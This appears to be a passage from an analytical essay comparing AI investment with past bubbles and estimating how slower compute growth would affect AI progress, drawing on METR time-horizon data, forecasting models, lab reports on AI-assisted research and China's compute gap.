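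Comparisons of annual spending are no more consistent. SBI Funds Management, an Indian asset manager, estimates that AI investment will average 3.6% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, compared with 1.1% for the dot-com boom and 2.2% for the railroads. At those rates, cumulative AI investment would reach 25% of a year's GDP around the end of 2031, as Barron's expects, but dot-com investment would have taken more than twenty years to reach that level.

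Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) describes AI as having dwarfed past bubbles, including the railways, which is true in dollars but not relative to the size of the economy. British railway investment reached about 7% of GDP in 1847, while US investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks was 1.4% of GDP in early 2026.

### What the cases can say about timing

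Lists of famous booms nearly always consist of booms that collapsed, because people remember those. Researchers can use them to learn how a collapse spreads and what outlasts it, but to estimate how likely a collapse is, they also need to study booms that ended well.

In *Bubbles for Fama* (2017), Greenwood, Shleifer and You found 40 cases since 1928 in which a US industry's shares at least doubled in two years and beat the market by 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, prices fell by 40% or more within the next two years. The other 19 included health companies, whose shares doubled between 1976 and 1978 and then rose by more than 65% a year for another three years.

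The risk of a crash increased with the size of the rise. It was about 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 percentage points, 53% at 100 points and 80% at 150. These percentages are less certain than they look because the 40 cases are not independent. Four of them, for example, belong to the dot-com bubble.

Greenwood and colleagues also compared the industries that crashed with those that did not. In those that crashed, shares had become more volatile, prices had risen more abruptly, newer companies had outperformed older ones, and companies had sold more new shares. On this evidence, the roughly $370 billion of share sales that AI companies have announced or completed in 2026 is a warning sign. Sales growth did not help to identify which US industries would crash, though it helped somewhat in other countries. This weakens the argument that AI is safe because its revenue is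 rising so fast.

Studies that start from inventions instead of share prices also find that bubbles are common but not universal. *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, by Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and colleagues, tested 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. It detected bubbles in about 73% of them, and the bubbles were larger for better-known innovations, according to Wealth Professional's *Study of 175 years of data reveals insights*.

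In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch compared 58 technologies, some of which had bubbles and some of which did not. They identified four causes of bubbles: uncertainty about the technology, a persuasive story, inexperienced investors, and companies whose shares are a bet on that technology alone. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 let the public buy shares in a very large company that is a bet on AI alone.

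These studies concern share prices, and construction can continue after prices fall, as it did on the British railways. They also treat each industry as a single unit. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, call comparisons with earlier booms "useful but dangerous" and argue that the risk differs between parts of the AI industry. In May 2026 they saw strong profits at the leading chip companies but signs of a bubble in speculative data-centre projects and some privately owned developers.

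Three or four past investment booms are too few to establish a normal length, so they are a weak guide to when AI investment will peak. In a chart by Vanguard, investment in railroads and post-war car factories peaked around the fifth year of each boom, and telecom investment peaked between the fifth and sixth. The chart puts AI between its third and fourth years, so if AI followed the same pattern, its peak would come about two years later. That estimate also depends on which year counts as the first.

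People who recognise a bubble usually do so before prices peak. In the 21 cases that crashed, prices took an average of six months to peak after Greenwood and colleagues' test first identified the industry, and rose another 30% in that time. The economist Robert Shiller drew attention to high US share prices in December 1996, and they doubled before they fell.

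## What slower growth in computing power would do to AI progress

If AI investment fell, developers would still have tens of millions of chips and would keep using them to improve their models. The pace of improvement would depend on whether better methods could make up for buying fewer new chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argued that they could not, because developers find better methods by running experiments, which also need compute. By their reasoning, progress would slow roughly in proportion to the growth in computing power.

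### How METR measures progress

The forecast uses the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collected more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and paid experts to do most of them. It runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5, a 2025 model, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

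GPT-5's chance of success varied widely among tasks of that length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third and never solved another third. The tasks have clear goals that a computer can check, unlike much real work. METR's experts were also new to the material, so an employee who already knew it would often have been faster.

### From compute to time horizon

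Whitfill and colleagues start from the idea that a model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used to train it. If methods become twice as efficient, the same training run is worth twice as many FLOP:

**time horizon = a function of (algorithmic efficiency × training compute), or Y = F(A × C)**

Algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments. The model borrows a standard equation from the economics of research, in which E is the compute used for experiments:

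**dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ**

The exponent λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. That rate can be steady only if A^β rises as fast as E^λ, so in the long run:

**growth in algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth in experimental compute**

Now suppose that training and experiments each keep a constant share of a developer's research compute. The two equations then combine into one:

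**growth in time horizon = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth in research compute**

Here ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Growth rates in these equations are logarithmic, so halving the growth rate of compute means that compute doubles every year instead of quadrupling. The paper estimates ε at about 0.45 and takes a value of about 0.95 for λ ÷ β from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, the time horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. If compute quadruples every year, the time horizon doubles about every 7 months, which matches METR's trend from 2019 to 2025. If compute only doubles every year, the time horizon takes nearly 14 months to double.

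The paper tested part of this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each is a family of models of different sizes trained by nearly the same methods, so differences within a family should mostly reflect compute. If ε is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for each family. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in 30 results spanning a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. Meta trained Llama models of every size on the same text, so the paper also corrected for the amount of data each model had, which raised the figure to 95%.

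This is reasonable evidence that more training compute lengthens the time horizon at a fairly steady rate. But it comes from only two model families, and most of the time horizons are estimates from other benchmarks. The test also held methods fixed, so it could not show whether algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments, which is the more disputed half of the argument.

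### The forecast delays

To forecast the effect of a slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used the spending plans that OpenAI had in 2025. On those plans, the company's compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. Compared with a simple extension of METR's trend, the milestones arrive late:

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | about 2 years |
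| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | about 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the growth in computing power they need comes after it begins. If the growth rate halves, a milestone one year away takes two years, and one six years away takes twelve.

The delays could also be longer. In the tests on Llama and Qwen, extra compute seemed to help the largest models a little less. A curve that allows for this fits slightly better, and it raises the projected delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50% reliability from two years to seven. But OpenAI has raised its spending plans since the forecast, which would postpone the slowdown. The paper describes the scenario as mainly illustrative.

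### What has happened to the trend since

AI models have improved faster than the forecast's trend line. In the update that introduced its current set of tasks, METR (2026) found that the time horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 (3.6-fold growth a year), but every 130.8 days since 2023 (6.9-fold growth a year).

Growth in compute did not speed up to match. Under the equation, a 6.9-fold rise in the time horizon requires research compute to grow about 9-fold a year, but OpenAI's total compute grew only about 4-fold. Something else must have contributed, possibly reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Developers had used little compute for it before, so they could scale it up very quickly for a while. If this is the explanation, growth in the time horizon should slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of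 the compute.

Part of the acceleration may also come from how AI time horizons are measured. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are little harder for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a problem for any forecast that treats every doubling as equally difficult, including the one by Whitfill and colleagues.

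Other errors matter less for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks changed doubling times by less than 10%, but the time horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

The best models are also now too capable for METR's tests to measure well. METR has warned since May 2026 that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The title of its November update, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as harder to measure.

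The forecast dates depend heavily on the doubling time, which is uncertain. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the 80% time horizon reached 4 hours in early 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching a working month, about 167 hours, would take 5.4 more doublings. At the pace since 2023, that would happen in early 2028. With one doubling every 7 months, it would happen in 2029, and with one every 14 months, in 2032.

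### If spending stalls or halves

A bust would slow growth in compute more than OpenAI's plans imply, but it would not stop it. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year. The past year's purchases then make up 60% of the stock (1 − 1 ÷ 2.5). If spending stays flat and a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, the long-run average Epoch AI gives, then after three years:

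**stock = 1 + 0.6 × (1.3 + 1.3² + 1.3³) ≈ 4.1 times today's**

The table compares this with continued growth and with a bust in which spending immediately halves and stays at that level. In all three cases, we assume that owners retire no chips.

| Stock of compute (today = 1) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 | 6.3 | 15.6 |
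| Spending stays flat | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Spending halves, then stays flat | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

Three years of flat spending would therefore add as much compute as the old trend would have added in about a year and a half. If spending halved, three years would add about as much as one year of the old trend. Growth would also slow over time, even with flat spending, from a 1.8-fold rise in the stock of compute in the first year to less than 1.5-fold in the third.

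If a developer's research compute grew in proportion to the world's stock, the equation above implies that the time horizon would grow about 11-fold over three years on trend, 3.5-fold if spending stayed flat and 2.3-fold if it halved. Models would still improve after a halving, but at about a third of the former pace.

These results depend on how long chips last. If owners had to retire chips after three years, none of today's stock would remain at the end of the period. The final stock would be 3.1 times today's with flat spending and 1.6 times if spending halved. Faster improvement in chips would increase the stock. At the recent rate of 49% a year, flat spending would bring it to 5.2 times today's.

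Individual developers could do much better or worse than the average. A company that doubled its share of the world's chips while spending was flat would have about 8 times its current compute after three years, roughly half what it would have had if the trend had continued. A company that relied on investors to pay the rent on its chips might have to give some of them up.

Existing abilities would also keep getting cheaper to use, though researchers disagree about how quickly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, multiplies three yearly rates: 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from higher investment and 3-fold from better algorithms. If investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed AI task at least 4-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion in computing today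 would cost about $250,000 in six years.

That estimate assumes that algorithms keep improving 3-fold a year without a growing supply of chips. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, they could not sustain that pace. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow about 1.5-fold a year too, and the same work would still cost about $9 million after six years. The comparison is loose, because one estimate concerns the cost of running models and the other the cost of training them. But it shows that the projected cost depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress needs more compute.

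### Whether AI researchers could replace chips

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, think algorithmic progress could speed up even if the number of chips stayed the same. Once AI systems can do most of the work of AI researchers, a developer could run a very large number of them to choose experiments more carefully, test ideas on small models and write more efficient code. Each improvement would let the same chips run more experiments or more AI researchers, leading to further improvements. People call this recursive self-improvement, or a software intelligence explosion if it happens without new hardware.

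The usual reply is that researchers still have to test their ideas. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and a laboratory with a thousand good ideas but only enough chips to test ten gains little from a thousand more. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so they compete with the experiments for compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume this reply is correct. They leave research labour out of their main model and say that their forecast would stop applying if a software intelligence explosion began.

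An appendix to their paper adds labour back in, using an estimate for OpenAI in which labour accounts for about 67% of the input to algorithmic research and compute for 33%. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth in compute would cut growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Labour makes so little difference because growth in training compute slows in either case, and because the calculation assumes that the number of researchers keeps growing at its old rate.

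If AI counts as labour, that rate could be far higher. By the same equation, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to make up for a fall in compute growth from 4-fold to 2-fold. No company could hire people that quickly, but the amount of work its AI agents do might well grow that fast. But the equation assumes that labour can substitute for compute at the same rate however scarce compute becomes. Under that assumption, ten times as much labour has the same effect as 4.7 times as much labour and compute together. If research instead needs labour and compute in fairly fixed proportions, most of the extra labour would be wasted.

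METR has tested how well AI agents do research when they have to pay for their experiments. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The volunteers had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% cut took a person about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. Six AI models then tried to improve on an already fast version, with up to $10,000 each for compute and running costs. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the agents were more cost-effective than people only up to budgets of between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made none. Experiments in this contest are very cheap, so it should favour anyone with plenty of labour and few chips. However, developers have since released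 much stronger models than those tested.

OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute in one question and 40% of its staff in another. OpenAI treats the answers as a sign of how much researchers value the agents, but they also suggest a limit to how far agents can replace chips at present. A team whose compute quadruples every year would recover from a 30% cut in about three months, so on this evidence the agents of 2026 are worth at least a few months of growth in compute, though not obviously several years.

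Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the speed of research from the question of whether improvements build on each other. In his model, self-improvement amplifies itself when this ratio is above 1:

**R = (share of a gain that reaches the next model × gain in research productivity) ÷ increase in difficulty**

The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an improvement could make research 20% more productive, half of that benefit survives testing and reaches the next model, and further progress becomes 8% harder. Then R is 0.5 × 20 ÷ 8 = 1.25, and each round of improvement leads to a larger one. Extra compute makes every round quicker but does not appear in the ratio, so a slowdown in chip purchases would not by itself end the process. But Burtsev notes that a shortage of capacity for experiments can reduce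 the share of the benefit that reaches the next model. If that share fell from 50% to 30%, R would drop to 0.75 and the gains would die away.

### What the laboratories report

Google DeepMind's October 2026 report on its Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant overall acceleration in AI research. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to correct or contribute to about 88% of changes. DeepMind's index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but this increase of about 30% was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to higher investment and more compute.

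Six weeks later DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different account, attributing the laboratory's faster progress to advances in recursive self-improvement, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). DeepMind had released more models by then, so both accounts could be true. The October report is stronger evidence because it includes measurements and the interview did not.

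The best evidence for acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data. Since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on its own capability index, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

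METR also looked for limits that might stop the acceleration. It reported no evidence that a shortage of compute for training or experiments would do so in the next 12 months, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR was not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

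Taken at face value, a doubling in the pace of research would cancel out the effect of halving the growth in compute, but METR's finding does not show what would happen if compute grew more slowly. METR found that compute did not start to grow faster, and Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about 4-fold a year at the time. AI agents may be most useful to a laboratory that has plenty of new chips to test the agents' ideas.

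Reports of individual productivity suggest such a limit. Anthropic's staff said they were on average about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model, while progress had only doubled. *My picture of the present in AI* earlier estimated that engineering work was 1.6 times as fast but AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. People often overestimate how much a tool helps them, but if these figures are even roughly right, something other than labour is holding research back, and compute for experiments is an obvious candidate.

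Naam doubts that AI caused so much of the acceleration. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. He also calculates that AI models succeed at real research tasks 80% of the time only if the tasks take a person no more than about 9 minutes at Google or 16 minutes at OpenAI. Benchmark scores suggest they can handle much longer tasks. But the models are improving quickly. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. They did better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at launching them (35%).

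### China as a test

Chinese developers have had much less compute than American ones, partly because of US export controls. Pilz and colleagues' 2025 survey of AI supercomputers found that about 15% of the total computing power was in China, a fifth of the US share. Chinese companies nevertheless make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Stewart reports that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's capability index. The average gap was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and slightly wider than in October 2025.

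The model by Whitfill and colleagues suggests that the gap should stay steady. A country that always has a fifth of the leader's compute reaches each level later, but its compute grows just as fast, so it does not fall further behind. The actual delay is surprisingly short, however. If leading developers' compute grows 4-fold a year, a fivefold disadvantage should cause a delay of about 14 months. If Chinese developers also got every American improvement in algorithms immediately and for free, the delay should still be about 7 months.

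Copying probably explains much of the difference. Laboratories publish some of their methods, researchers change jobs, and the release of a new kind of model shows competitors which approach works. A developer can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, which lets it skip many of the experiments that the stronger model's developer had to run. In 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using this technique, called distillation.

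Chinese companies also have more access to advanced chips than the survey's figures suggest. They have bought Nvidia chips that comply with the export rules, and smugglers have brought in others. Some companies also rent computing power in foreign data centres, which such a survey counts under another country. Chinese companies also reduce the compute they need, for example by building models such as Kimi K2.6 that use only a small part of their parameters for each token.

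The real gap may be wider than four months, because American laboratories withhold their strongest models for a time, as METR saw at Anthropic, and the index compares only models that outsiders can test. A developer can also tune a model to do well on familiar benchmarks. But even a one-year gap would be small for a fivefold difference in compute.

China's record is therefore good evidence that a developer with fewer chips can stay close behind a leader with more, but much weaker evidence that progress would continue at the present pace if compute stopped growing everywhere. Chinese developers' own compute has been growing too, and in a worldwide slowdown the leaders would have no one ahead of them to copy.
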